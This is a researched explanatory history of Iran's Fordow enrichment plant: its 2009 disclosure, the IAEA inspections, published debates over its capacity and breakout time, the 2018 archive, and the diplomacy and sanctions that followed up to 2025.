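At the White House briefing, a reporter asked why the government had not warned the world years earlier, before the plant was nearly finished. An official answered that an earlier warning would have been "a terrible mistake", because a facility in early construction could have several uses.

If the three governments had exposed the tunnels in 2007, Iran could have called them a storage bunker and shown inspectors an empty hall, much as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri in 1999. It could then have put its centrifuges in another mountain. The agencies would have lost a site they were already watching and gained no proof. Once Iran had installed equipment that only an enrichment plant needs, it could much less easily claim the site had another purpose, and starting again elsewhere was more expensive.

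Early exposure could also have endangered the people who supplied the information. Iran arrested Akbari later in 2008 and held him for four months on suspicion of spying for Britain, but he did not confess and powerful friends vouched for him. He moved to London, and returned to Iran in 2019 after a senior official told him the country needed his help. Iran arrested him again and hanged him in January 2023. Two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guards told The New York Times that Iran had identified him as the source on Fordow with help from Russian intelligence. The 2009 disclosure did not immediately give him away, but a source can remain in danger for years after the information is used.

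The Iraq war was another reason for caution. President Barack Obama said he had held the information back because it was important "to make sure the intelligence is right". A second false alarm about a Middle Eastern weapons program would have made any later warning much easier to dismiss. The Washington Post reported that officials also thought the Bush administration's accusations against Iran had been too vague and had left even European allies doubtful.

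Obama had also offered Iran direct talks. If the United States had revealed the plant just as Iran was agreeing to meet, "we would have been accused of torpedoing the process," a Western diplomat said in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. Waiting until the talks would also let the Americans see whether Iran would mention the plant without being asked. According to TIME, if Iran had refused to come, Obama would have revealed the site in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September.

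### The risks of waiting

Iran kept building while the agencies watched. By September 2009, American officials thought the plant would not have all its centrifuges installed for at least a few months and could not start enriching uranium before 2010. That left some time, but the estimate could have been wrong. Jacquard told TIME that the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once and grew more anxious as they learned more, while the Americans grew more patient.

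The secret was also likely to leak, because the British information had reached Israel and several other Western services in 2008. American officials eventually learned that Iran had discovered it was being watched, but accounts differ on when they learned this. The New York Times reported late spring 2009, and The Washington Post reported early September.

The date matters for judging the decision to wait. Until early 2009, the governments had good reason to wait, because they lacked convincing evidence and Iran did not know that they were watching. If Iran found out in the spring, both reasons had largely gone by summer. Iran could then prepare a cover story, remove documents or announce the plant itself. Yet Obama did not order a joint presentation with the British and French until late July, after Iran had suppressed the protests over its June election. But if the Americans learned only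 in September that Iran had found out, they lost very little time.

The secrecy also put those who hadn't been told about the plant at a disadvantage. The IAEA kept reporting on Iran, and Russia and China discussed sanctions, without knowing it existed. The public version of the 2007 estimate, which found that Iran had halted its weapons program, had greatly weakened the American case for sanctions. News of a second secret enrichment plant might have strengthened that case somewhat in 2008, though there was less evidence of the plant then.

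### The week of the disclosure

The American, British and French agencies finished their presentation in time for the General Assembly. Obama wanted it ready in case Iran refused to negotiate, the news leaked or Iran declared the plant itself. In early September Iran agreed to meet the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in Geneva on 1 October. The weekend before the General Assembly, American officials had still not decided when to use the presentation. The New York Times reconstructed the next few days from interviews with officials who, it noted, wanted the story told because it helped their case.

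On Monday 21 September, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it had decided to build "a new pilot fuel enrichment plant" to enrich uranium to at most 5 percent. Iran said construction was under way and promised more information "in an appropriate and due time". The letter contained so little detail that the Americans could only assume it referred to Fordow.

On Tuesday evening, IAEA officials in New York told two of Obama's advisers about the letter. Five of his closest national security aides discussed what to recommend into the early hours at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel. They feared that others would accept Iran's account that Fordow was a small pilot plant declared in good time.

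Obama met his advisers on Wednesday morning, and they decided to publish their own evidence. That afternoon, he told Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, about Fordow at a previously scheduled meeting. He had already met China's president, Hu Jintao, without mentioning the plant, so a White House adviser informed Chinese officials.

European officials wanted Obama to accuse Iran on Thursday, when he was due to chair the UN Security Council. The White House refused because it had not yet properly briefed the IAEA or US allies, and because Obama did not want to distract from a nuclear weapons resolution he was steering through the Council. During the session, his national security adviser, James Jones, led his Russian counterpart out of the chamber and told him that the United States was about to go public about Fordow. Jones then sent an aide to fetch his Chinese counterpart.

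That afternoon in Vienna, intelligence officers from the three countries briefed the IAEA. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* dates the briefing to Wednesday, but Obama and his officials said it took place on Thursday. The State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to every American embassy, also dates it to Thursday.

On Friday morning, Obama, President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown of Britain made statements about the plant at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh (The White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). Obama called on the IAEA to investigate immediately, and Sarkozy said sanctions would have to follow if Iran had not changed course by December. Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany could not attend but endorsed Obama's remarks. The same day, the IAEA asked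 Iran for design information and access to the plant.

### Why did Iran write the letter?

American officials told reporters that Iran wrote because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran's leaders said they had declared the plant voluntarily and well ahead of time. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, relying on the old version of Code 3.1, argued that Iran had given 18 months' notice when it needed to give only six.

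American officials were less certain in writing than they sounded in Pittsburgh about why Iran had revealed the plant. The *Public Points* say only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter. In the written answers, the intelligence agencies said of Iran's reasons, "We do not know." Porter's *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Global Issues, 2009) points to such weaknesses and challenges the official claim that the United States had caught Iran hiding the plant.

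Under Iran's reading of the rules, it had to give 180 days' notice before starting the plant, so its letter of 21 September 2009 allowed a start from 20 March 2010 onward. If Iran planned to start the plant that spring, which American estimates did not rule out, it was writing at about the last moment its rule allowed, and would have had to write whether or not anyone had found the plant. But if the plant would not open for 18 months, as Ahmadinejad said, Iran could have waited another year. Something other than the deadline must then have led it to write when it did, so Iran's own timetable makes the American explanation more plausible.

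That reason could have been the coming talks in Geneva. On 22 September, the day after its letter about Fordow, Iran gave the IAEA preliminary design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, which the agency had been requesting since December 2007. According to the IAEA, Iran said in both letters that it wanted to cooperate and denied that it had a legal duty to disclose the projects. Iran seems to have wanted to arrive at the talks with fewer undeclared projects.

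Ahmadinejad's reaction also casts some doubt on the American account that Iran wrote its letter because it expected exposure. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that he seemed surprised and angry in an interview with TIME shortly before the announcement, asking, "Mr. Obama is about to say this?" If Iran had expected exposure, its president should have been prepared. But he may not have known what his own security services knew, or he may have hoped that the letter would make a public accusation look pointless.

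Iran most likely sent the letter when it did because it feared exposure, with the talks as an added incentive. The letter's vagueness fits this explanation better than goodwill, because a short letter was enough to let Iran deny that the plant was secret, while a country seeking credit for openness would have had good reason to describe the plant and invite inspectors. Iran later said it had built Fordow so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed Natanz, which gave it a motive to hide the plant for as long as possible even if it did not want a bomb. But the officials would not explain how Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered, so outsiders cannot check whether it had.

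### Winning over Russia and China

The three governments needed Iran to let inspectors in, and they needed Russia and China, which each had a veto, to allow new UN sanctions. They therefore gave the evidence to the IAEA before making it public. The briefing in Vienna also covered the workshops that supplied Fordow and how Iran had decided to build it, so that inspectors would know what to ask for. Officials then went through the technical evidence with Russia, China and Germany.

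Obama's public demands were modest enough to be hard to oppose. He asked Iran to cooperate with the IAEA and come to the talks ready to take concrete steps, and his officials declined to discuss which sanctions might follow. American embassies asked their host governments for public support but were not allowed to give them the talking points in writing. An exile group had just announced that it had found other secret nuclear sites in Iran, and the State Department told its diplomats to make clear that these were not the Qom plant.

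The approach helped inspectors get access. On Saturday 26 September the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said they could visit, though he gave no date. He also complained of a Western plot and said the angry reaction had "shocked" him. Iran had by then described the plant as legal and ordinary, so keeping inspectors out would have been awkward.

Russia's response was encouraging but mixed. After Obama told him about the plant on Wednesday, Medvedev said that sanctions were rarely productive but "in some cases" inevitable. On Friday the Kremlin said the plant was a serious concern and violated Security Council decisions. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov was much gentler that day, giving Iran credit for notifying the IAEA and complaining that Russia's partners had not shared their information sooner, according to Scoop's *Medvedev, Putin, and Russia's Iran Policy*,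 a cable from the American embassy in Moscow. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said Russia would not support significant changes to its approach.

Medvedev also had another reason to be helpful. The week before, Obama had canceled a plan to put missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic, which Russia strongly opposed, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the intelligence from that of the concession. Fox News' *Official* (2015), a summary of a Washington Times report, quotes no named source but describes the cancellation as part of nine months of preparation for the disclosure. Officials may well have been preparing for that long, but they had not chosen a date, and Iran's letter largely determined it.

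China was more cautious. Its spokesman hoped that Iran would cooperate with the IAEA, and a deputy foreign minister, He Yafei, said that only dialogue could resolve the dispute. Iran supplied about 12 percent of China's oil imports, so China had an economic reason to avoid sanctions. Chinese officials also told the Americans that they wanted to study the intelligence and hear what inspectors found. An American official conceded that, after Iraq, the Chinese did not want to accept such claims without checking them.

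The inspectors reported on 16 November, and eleven days later the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution calling on Iran to stop building the plant. Crail, in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, reports that the vote was 25 to 3, with 6 abstentions, and that this was the Board's first resolution on Iran in nearly four years. Russia and China both voted for it. The resolution imposed no penalties, so supporting it was a much smaller commitment for them than supporting sanctions.

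## What did inspectors establish at Fordow, and what did they fail to learn?

IAEA inspectors spent two days at Fordow in October 2009 and confirmed that it was an unfinished enrichment plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. They could not establish when Iran had decided to build it or what it was for. Analysts tried to infer its purpose from its size, but the best evidence came in 2018, when Israel took Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran.

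### Two days inside the mountain

Iran agreed to an inspection on 4 October, when ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, visited Tehran. Two weeks later Iran sent preliminary design information, and on 26 and 27 October inspectors toured the site, about 20 km north of Qom. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), Iran gave them access to every area. The inspectors photographed the piping, took environmental samples and assessed the capacity of the equipment.

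Construction was well advanced, but Iran had not brought in any centrifuges. The inspectors found that Iran had installed but not yet connected the centrifuge mounting pads, pipes, electrical cabinets and cold traps, which freeze uranium gas so that workers can collect it. The plant had room for 16 cascades. Iran said it planned to use only the IR-1, the 1970s-era centrifuge it was already running at Natanz, but that it could refit the plant for more advanced models. It also said no nuclear material had entered the plant.

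Even without centrifuges, the equipment left no real doubt that Fordow was an enrichment plant. The layout matched the detailed description that several member states had given the IAEA. It also matched Iran's design information, but this was weaker evidence because Iran wrote it after the plant was exposed and had a month to change the building before inspectors saw it.

By mid-February 2010 inspectors had carried out five checks at Fordow, and there were still no centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010). Samples from two tanks contained a few particles of depleted uranium similar to particles found at Natanz. Iran said the tanks had come from Natanz, which was plausible because it had told inspectors in October that some of Fordow's equipment was from there.

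### Questions about dates and designers

Iran said the tunnels were one of several "contingency centers" it had prepared in case of attack, and that its Atomic Energy Organization had taken this one over in the second half of 2007 as a backup for Natanz. The satellite images of earlier construction did not disprove this account, because Iran could have dug the tunnels for something else. However, the member states' claim that design work on the enrichment plant began in 2006 contradicted Iran's account.

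To check Iran's account, the IAEA asked to speak to the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings. These could have shown whether engineers had planned the tunnels for centrifuges from the start. Iran replied in December that the area was originally meant for shelters "for various utilizations", but it did not say when it had decided to build another enrichment plant. The IAEA asked again in December and January, and by 18 February Iran had not answered the latest letter.

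Iranian officials did offer one technical argument, which a diplomat relayed to Crail. They said they had changed the number of centrifuges per cascade to fit the available space, which showed that nobody had designed the tunnel for enrichment. Each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges, while 3,000 machines in 16 cascades at Fordow came to about 190 each. However, engineers might also adjust the cascades to fit a tunnel they had dug for enrichment.

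Iran also called Fordow a "pilot" plant, but it already had a pilot plant at Natanz, where it tested new centrifuges singly and in groups of ten. Crail noted that Iran did not seem to be preparing Fordow for such small groups. This also made it less likely that Fordow was mainly for research, a possibility that American intelligence agencies had left open.

The inspectors also could not tell whether Fordow was the only secret plant. In October Iran said it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. The IAEA then asked whether Iran had decided to build any. Iran answered only that it would report facilities as its safeguards agreement required. Under Iran's reading of the rules, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

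### How quickly could Fordow make enough uranium for a bomb?

The inspectors confirmed the number of centrifuges and learned which type Iran planned to use, which made it easier to estimate what the plant could do. American officials had not known the type when they told reporters at the White House briefing that Fordow was "the right size" for "a bomb or two a year".

The calculation uses the separative work formula and its function V. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the waste, or "tails", still holds 0.3 percent uranium-235, each kilogram of product takes 218.25 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217.25 kg of tails:

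V(0.90) + 217.25 × V(0.003) − 218.25 × V(0.00711) = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193 SWU

For 27.8 kg, that is about 5,360 SWU and 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

Iran could save most of this work by starting with the 3.5 percent enriched uranium it was making at Natanz. If the tails were as rich as natural uranium, each kilogram of product would take 32.01 kg of feed:

V(0.90) + 31.01 × V(0.00711) − 32.01 × V(0.035) = 1.8 + 151.0 − 98.7 ≈ 54 SWU

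The total falls to about 1,500 SWU. The plant would need 890 kg of enriched uranium, or about 1,300 kg in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Iran estimated that it had produced 1,763 kg of this enriched gas at Natanz by the end of October 2009.

The hardest input to estimate is how much work each centrifuge does in a year. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, used 0.44 separative work units (SWU), based on IAEA measurements at Natanz. That figure can be checked against Natanz's output, which was 814 kg of enriched gas, containing about 550 kg of uranium, over 346 days. At their estimate of 0.46 percent uranium-235 in the tails, enriching each kilogram of uranium took about 3.3 SWU, for a total of roughly 1,800 SWU. Between 4,000 and 5,000 centrifuges were running, so each did the equivalent of 0.4 to 0.5 SWU over a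 full year.

Albright and Brannan (2009) argued in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment* that such figures were too low, because many of the centrifuges counted as running were probably idle or broken. They said output at Natanz had stayed level while the number of working machines fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, and they expected new machines at Fordow to produce 1.0 to 1.5 SWU each. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that the figures showing level output came from Iran's own logbooks. In the IAEA's calibrated measurements, output per machine rose only from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) put the current output at 0.5 SWU per machine but estimated the machine's capacity at 2 SWU.

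| SWU per centrifuge per year | Basis | Time from natural uranium | Time from 3.5 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Barzashka and Oelrich | 4.1 years | 14 months |
| 0.8 | Middle value | 2.2 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.0 | Albright and Brannan, low end | 1.8 years | 6 months |
| 1.5 | Albright and Brannan, high end | 1.2 years | 4 months |
| 2.0 | Iran Watch, estimated capacity | 11 months | 3 months |

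At 0.8 to 1 SWU per centrifuge, Fordow would have needed about two years to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, or six to eight months from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent.

These times are idealized. The formula assumes that streams of different enrichment never mix. In practice, mixing between stages and gas retained in the equipment waste some of the work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The 0.44 figure already includes such losses because it comes from whole cascades. The calculation assumes that all 3,000 centrifuges run all year and work equally well at every enrichment level. It leaves out the time needed to start the cascades and turn the gas into metal bomb parts. Albright and Brannan add that a bomb maker usually needs up to 20 percent more uranium to cover fabrication losses.

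### Was it too small for a weapons program?

Nobody in this debate thought Fordow could fuel a power station. A large reactor needs roughly 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, and 3,000 centrifuges producing 1 SWU a year each would supply 3 percent of that.

Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka, of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2009 that Fordow was also too small to be much use for weapons, and suggested that it made more sense as one of several secret plants. They estimated that it would take four years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium. Albright and Brannan, however, thought it could make enough for a bomb in about one year.

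The two sides disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs, as well as about the centrifuges. Albright and Brannan cited designs that use 15 to 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, defended the IAEA's larger quantity. She argued that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which would take longer to develop and almost certainly require a test. Albright and Brannan also assumed 0.5 percent tails, which cuts the enrichment work per kilogram from 193 to 154 SWU but nearly doubles the natural uranium required.

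The choice of feed matters more than any of this. To make one significant quantity a year from natural uranium, each centrifuge would need to do about 1.8 SWU, roughly four times what Barzashka and Oelrich measured at Natanz. With uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, 0.5 SWU would be enough, and 1 SWU would be enough for two bombs a year. The American estimate is therefore easy to believe if Iran started with enriched uranium, but the officials did not say what feed they assumed.

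That route was difficult because Iran's known stock of enriched uranium was at Natanz, under IAEA cameras and seals. One bomb would have required about three-quarters of it. The agency had made 31 unannounced inspections at Natanz since March 2007, about one a month, so it would probably have noticed the missing uranium well before Fordow finished enriching it.

Barzashka and Oelrich argued that once inspectors noticed, Iran would need to move fast, and would do better to expel them and use the much larger plant at Natanz. If Iran could have run all the roughly 8,700 centrifuges installed there at 0.8 to 1 SWU each, it would have needed only two to three months. Albright and Brannan replied that Iran would expect to be discovered and would want a plant that could survive an air attack. Both plans are plausible. Natanz was the better choice if Iran thought it could finish before anyone attacked;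 otherwise, Fordow was better.

Using natural uranium would also have risked detection, because the IAEA monitored the plant at Esfahan that turned it into gas. To avoid this, Iran would have needed a second, secret conversion plant.

Days after the article appeared, Iran announced plans for ten more plants. FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* suggested that this helped explain Fordow's small size. The announcement is only weak evidence that Fordow was one of several secret plants, because Iran made it in public. The IAEA's Board had also just censured Iran, which gave it a reason to sound defiant.

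There were also doubts about Iran's own explanation. FAS's *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that Fordow's capacity was too low for a useful backup to Natanz. That is true for Natanz at its planned size, but 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow would have been a substantial reserve for the roughly 4,000 that were enriching uranium at Natanz in November 2009.

*More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (Ford, 2009) raised a stronger objection. Natanz became public only in August 2002. If Iran already planned to enrich uranium at Fordow when construction began there that year, it could hardly have been responding to threats against Natanz, which it believed was still secret. But in 2009 nobody could show publicly that Iran had planned this so early.

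### The documents from Tehran

Israeli agents took about half a ton of records from the warehouse in early 2018. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on 30 April and said that Iran had designed Fordow for nuclear weapons "from the get-go", according to *PM Netanyahu presents conclusive proof of Iranian secret nuclear weapons program* (Israeli Prime Minister's Office, 2018). He was urging President Donald Trump to abandon the nuclear deal with Iran, so he had a political interest in how people read the documents.

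*The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) gives the most detailed account of what the archive contains about the site. Iran called it Al Ghadir and made it part of the Amad Plan, a program to build five nuclear warheads. A schedule from 2002 put construction of an enrichment plant between September 2001 and March 2004. Drawings of the tunnels and a photograph of support buildings match satellite images of Fordow, including the positions of the entrances, which is good evidence that Al Ghadir and Fordow are the same place.

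The evidence that the plant was meant to produce weapon-grade uranium comes mainly from two other documents. One is an undated draft agreement, which Israeli officials think is from 2001. Under it, the Defense Ministry would take over the Atomic Energy Organization's task of enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent. The other, which Israeli officials described to Albright, gives Al Ghadir's planned output as 45 kg of weapon-grade uranium hexafluoride a year. That contains about 30 kg of uranium, slightly more than one significant quantity.

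This figure helps explain the plant's size. Producing 30 kg from 3 percent enriched feed, with tails as rich as natural uranium, takes about 1,800 SWU. That is 0.6 SWU from each of 3,000 centrifuges, only a little more than Barzashka and Oelrich measured per centrifuge at Natanz. The same work would produce only about 9 kg from natural uranium. Barzashka and Oelrich were therefore right that Fordow was poorly suited to making bombs from natural uranium, but the planners intended to start with enriched uranium.

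One early layout in the archive also weakens the Iranian argument about odd cascade sizes. Albright and colleagues estimate that it shows 18 cascades of about 168 centrifuges, or roughly 3,000 in all. The cascades are in groups that could enrich uranium in three steps, to 20, 60 and then 90 percent. The layout was only one of several options, but it suggests that engineers were fitting centrifuges into the tunnel years before 2007.

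The draft agreement made the Atomic Energy Organization responsible for supplying the 3 percent uranium but did not name a source. Natanz was still secret in 2001, so the planners could have expected to use its enriched uranium without inspectors noticing. Doing so became much harder once Natanz was public and under safeguards. Iran would then have had to get enriched uranium from abroad or seize its own monitored stock. *New Information about Iran's Production of Uranium Hexafluoride under the Amad Plan* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) describes a separate project to mine uranium and convert it into gas for Al Ghadir. This project could have replaced the monitored conversion plant, but Iran would still have had to enrich the gas to 3 percent somewhere.

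*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) provides a partial check on the documents. Israeli intelligence officials briefed the Harvard researchers in January 2019. The researchers saw only a selection of the documents and had no authentication experts or Farsi speakers with them, so they could not verify the papers or rule out that others in the archive favored Iran. They still found the case for the archive's authenticity convincing, because the material was detailed and fit with public records.

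Iran says the archive is fabricated. Its UN mission called the idea that it would leave sensitive files in a Tehran warehouse "laughably absurd". Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, said the IAEA had confirmed in 2015 that the allegations were false, according to the Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. Arnold and colleagues point out that the agency had actually concluded that Iran made an organized effort toward nuclear weapons before 2003, and judged that this work went no further than studies and acquiring some technical skills.

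### Was Fordow still meant for weapons in 2009?

The archive largely ends in the mid-2000s, so it shows what Iran originally wanted from Fordow but not what the Atomic Energy Organization planned after taking over the site. Evidence about those later plans comes from observations inspectors made in October 2009, which the IAEA left out of its public report.

Albright and colleagues write that the inspectors saw two halls. In one, the piping was suitable for making low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were stripping out all the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the uranium. When the inspectors returned two weeks later, the piping was gone.

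Some inspectors, including centrifuge experts, suspected that Iran was hastily converting a hall designed for weapon-grade uranium. Highly enriched uranium can start an accidental chain reaction if too much is in one place, so a plant feeds it in from small containers. Natural uranium comes in much larger tanks, which would not have fitted in the original space. The other equipment the inspectors saw also seemed designed for small flows of highly enriched gas. ElBaradei, however, publicly described Fordow as "nothing to be worried about".

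Some evidence also counts against the inspectors' suspicion. A member state later obtained what was reportedly a cascade drawing from 2007, showing plans to produce low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran could have drawn it as a cover story, or kept two designs and chosen between them as circumstances changed. FDD's *Summary of Report* (2019) acknowledges that not everyone accepts the inspectors' view but calls it the most convincing explanation.

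The construction work in the second hall fits that explanation better than a forgotten coat of paint. But an enlarged feed area shows more about what Iran wanted inspectors to see in October 2009 than about whether its leaders had decided to make a bomb. By early 2012 Iran had given the IAEA four different descriptions of the plant's purpose. The original drawings the agency requested in 2009 could show which design came first.

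## What did diplomacy achieve at Fordow in the years after disclosure?

Diplomacy kept inspectors in Fordow for more than 15 years, though it did not stop Iran from finishing the plant. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran enriched no uranium there for almost four years. It restarted enrichment in November 2019, after the United States had left the deal, and had enriched uranium to 60 percent there by the time American bombers struck in June 2025. Inspectors have not been back since the strike.

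### The Board's resolution

The Board's resolution of 27 November 2009 was a more direct result of the disclosure than any later diplomatic step. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IAEA board votes to censure Iran*, Iran's admission that it was building Fordow triggered the vote. Only Cuba, Malaysia and Venezuela voted against it. Brazil and Turkey, which later tried to mediate, abstained.

*Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2009) gave the Security Council the full text of the IAEA Board's resolution on Iran. The Board urged Iran to stop construction at Fordow immediately, explain the plant's purpose and history, and confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility. The Board also said that Iran's late declaration of Fordow had reduced confidence that the country had no more hidden sites.

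Iran kept building and threatened to end its voluntary cooperation with the IAEA, but it ruled out barring inspectors or leaving the NPT. For Fordow, continued inspections mattered more than the resolution. As Crail notes, the plant came under regular safeguards once Iran declared it, so inspectors could keep returning even if Iran ignored the Board.

### The fuel swap

The American envoy to the IAEA, Glyn Davies, said the vote was also meant to push Iran into accepting a fuel swap. Iran needed fuel for a small research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes and runs on uranium enriched to about 20 percent. On 1 October 2009, six days after the disclosure, Iran agreed in principle to trade some of its own uranium for finished fuel. Under the IAEA's draft agreement, Iran would ship about 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia by the end of the year for further enrichment.

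The swap would not have touched Fordow itself, but it would have removed the material that made the plant most dangerous. Fordow needed about 1,300 kg of 3.5 percent enriched gas to produce one significant quantity. Iran had 1,763 kg at the end of October and was adding about 85 kg a month, so a shipment at the end of December would have left it with roughly 730 kg:

(1,300 − 730) ÷ 85 ≈ 7 months

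Iran would therefore have needed about seven months to rebuild a bomb's worth of feed, which gave negotiators useful time but set no lasting limit.

France, Russia and the United States accepted the draft in October, but Iran wavered. On 19 November its foreign minister said that no uranium would leave the country. Five days later a spokesman denied that anyone had objected to sending it abroad, but asked for a simultaneous exchange because Iran feared giving up its uranium and never receiving the fuel. ElBaradei, in his last days as the IAEA's director general, called this "an extreme case of distrust" and suggested that Turkey hold the uranium in the meantime. Iran turned the deal down.

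It is hard to say how much the disclosure affected these talks. Iran had agreed to meet the six powers before the plant became public, and it had its own reasons for wanting the fuel. The disclosure may have made Iran more eager to look cooperative in Geneva, but if so, the effect faded within weeks.

In May 2010 Iran accepted something close to ElBaradei's suggestion when it signed the Tehran Declaration with Brazil and Turkey, offering to deposit 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium in Turkey. But at the earlier rate of production, its stock would have grown to about 2,300 kg by then, so the same shipment would have left it with 1,100 kg, nearly enough for a bomb. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 percent itself.

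### Resolution 1929

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010 by 12 votes to 2. Lebanon abstained, and Brazil and Turkey voted against it because they wanted to give their declaration time to work. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), the resolution expanded an arms embargo, tightened restrictions on finance and shipping, and named 41 more people and organisations as targets. The Council promised to suspend the sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment.

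Several Western ambassadors used Fordow to justify their votes. The French ambassador, Gérard Araud, said Iran had built a secret military facility that was far too small for civilian purposes. But the disclosure was supposed to win Russia's and China's votes, and the UN's summaries of their speeches don't mention the plant. Russia's ambassador complained more generally that Iran was not cooperating with the IAEA.

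Harvey and Sabatini, in *Russia's Lukewarm Support for International Sanctions against Iran*, traced Russia's position until the spring of 2010. In early September 2009, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov was still reluctant to support tougher sanctions. Fordow then came as "a giant surprise to the Russians", an American official told reporters. In November, President Dmitry Medvedev said Russia might support sanctions if Iran did not commit to the fuel swap. After Iran rejected the swap and announced that it would enrich uranium to 20 percent, Russia joined France and the United States in calling the enrichment decision "wholly unjustified". Harvey and Sabatini conclude that Russia changed its policy because of Iran's overall stubbornness, of which Fordow was one part.

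Russia may also have had reasons unrelated to Iran's behavior. The Tokyo Foundation points to Obama's revised missile defense plans, the election of a pro-Russian president in Ukraine, and a civil nuclear agreement with Russia that Obama sent back to Congress just before the draft resolution reached the Council. The United States also lifted sanctions on three Russian organisations it had accused of helping Iran's nuclear program, though the State Department denied doing so to win Russia's vote, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Lifts Sanctions Linked to Iran*.

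The Council had imposed three rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2008, when only a few governments knew anything about Fordow, so the disclosure was not necessary to get sanctions through. The disclosure probably made a fourth, tougher round easier to argue for, but the failed swap seems to have mattered more to Russia, which had helped design it. If Iran had shipped its uranium in December 2009, Russia would probably have resisted new sanctions even with Fordow exposed.

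### Fordow's record

| Period | Highest enrichment at Fordow | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2009 – Dec 2011 | None | Iran finishes the plant and brings in centrifuges |
| Dec 2011 – Jan 2014 | 20 percent | Sanctions tighten |
| Jan 2014 – Jan 2016 | 5 percent | Interim agreement with the six powers |
| Jan 2016 – Nov 2019 | None | Iran observes the 2015 deal's terms for Fordow |
| Nov 2019 – Jan 2021 | 5 percent | Iran restarts enrichment after the US withdrawal |
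| Jan 2021 – Nov 2022 | 20 percent | Iran ends the deal's extra inspections |
| Nov 2022 – June 2025 | 60 percent | Talks on restoring the deal fail |

Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in the winter of 2011 to 2012, eighteen months after Resolution 1929. It said the uranium was for the Tehran reactor. Iran was still defying the Security Council's order to stop enriching, but IAEA inspectors visited the plant regularly and could measure what it produced.

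The higher enrichment made the plant more dangerous, and the separative work formula shows by how much. Starting from 60 percent, with tails as rich as natural uranium, each kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 1.506 kg of feed:

V(0.90) + 0.506 × V(0.00711) − 1.506 × V(0.60) = 1.76 + 2.46 − 0.12 ≈ 4.1 SWU

For the 27.8 kg in one significant quantity, that comes to about 115 SWU.

| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Work left |
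|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 890 kg | 1,500 SWU |
| 20 percent | 130 kg | 430 SWU |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 115 SWU |

By 2013 Iran had installed about 2,700 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow but was using only about 700 of them to enrich uranium. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent under the interim agreement that took effect in January 2014.

The 2015 deal then made Fordow a research center on paper, and barred Iran from enriching uranium or keeping any nuclear material there for 15 years. Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, in six cascades, in one of the two halls, and had to move the rest into storage under IAEA monitoring. Two of the six cascades could spin without uranium while Iran converted them to make stable isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses, and the other four had to stand idle.

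Iran could still enrich at Natanz. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) gives the national limits as 5,060 operating IR-1 centrifuges, enrichment of 3.67 percent and a stock of 300 kg. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb. At 0.8 to 1 SWU per centrifuge, and with the permitted stock as a head start, the centrifuges at Natanz would have needed 10 to 13 months. If Fordow's 2,700 centrifuges had also been running, the time would have fallen to 7 to 9 months. By this rough measure, closing Fordow accounted for about four months of the year's warning.

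The deal also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which inspections at Fordow could not cover. Another hidden plant would therefore have needed a hidden supply of centrifuges.

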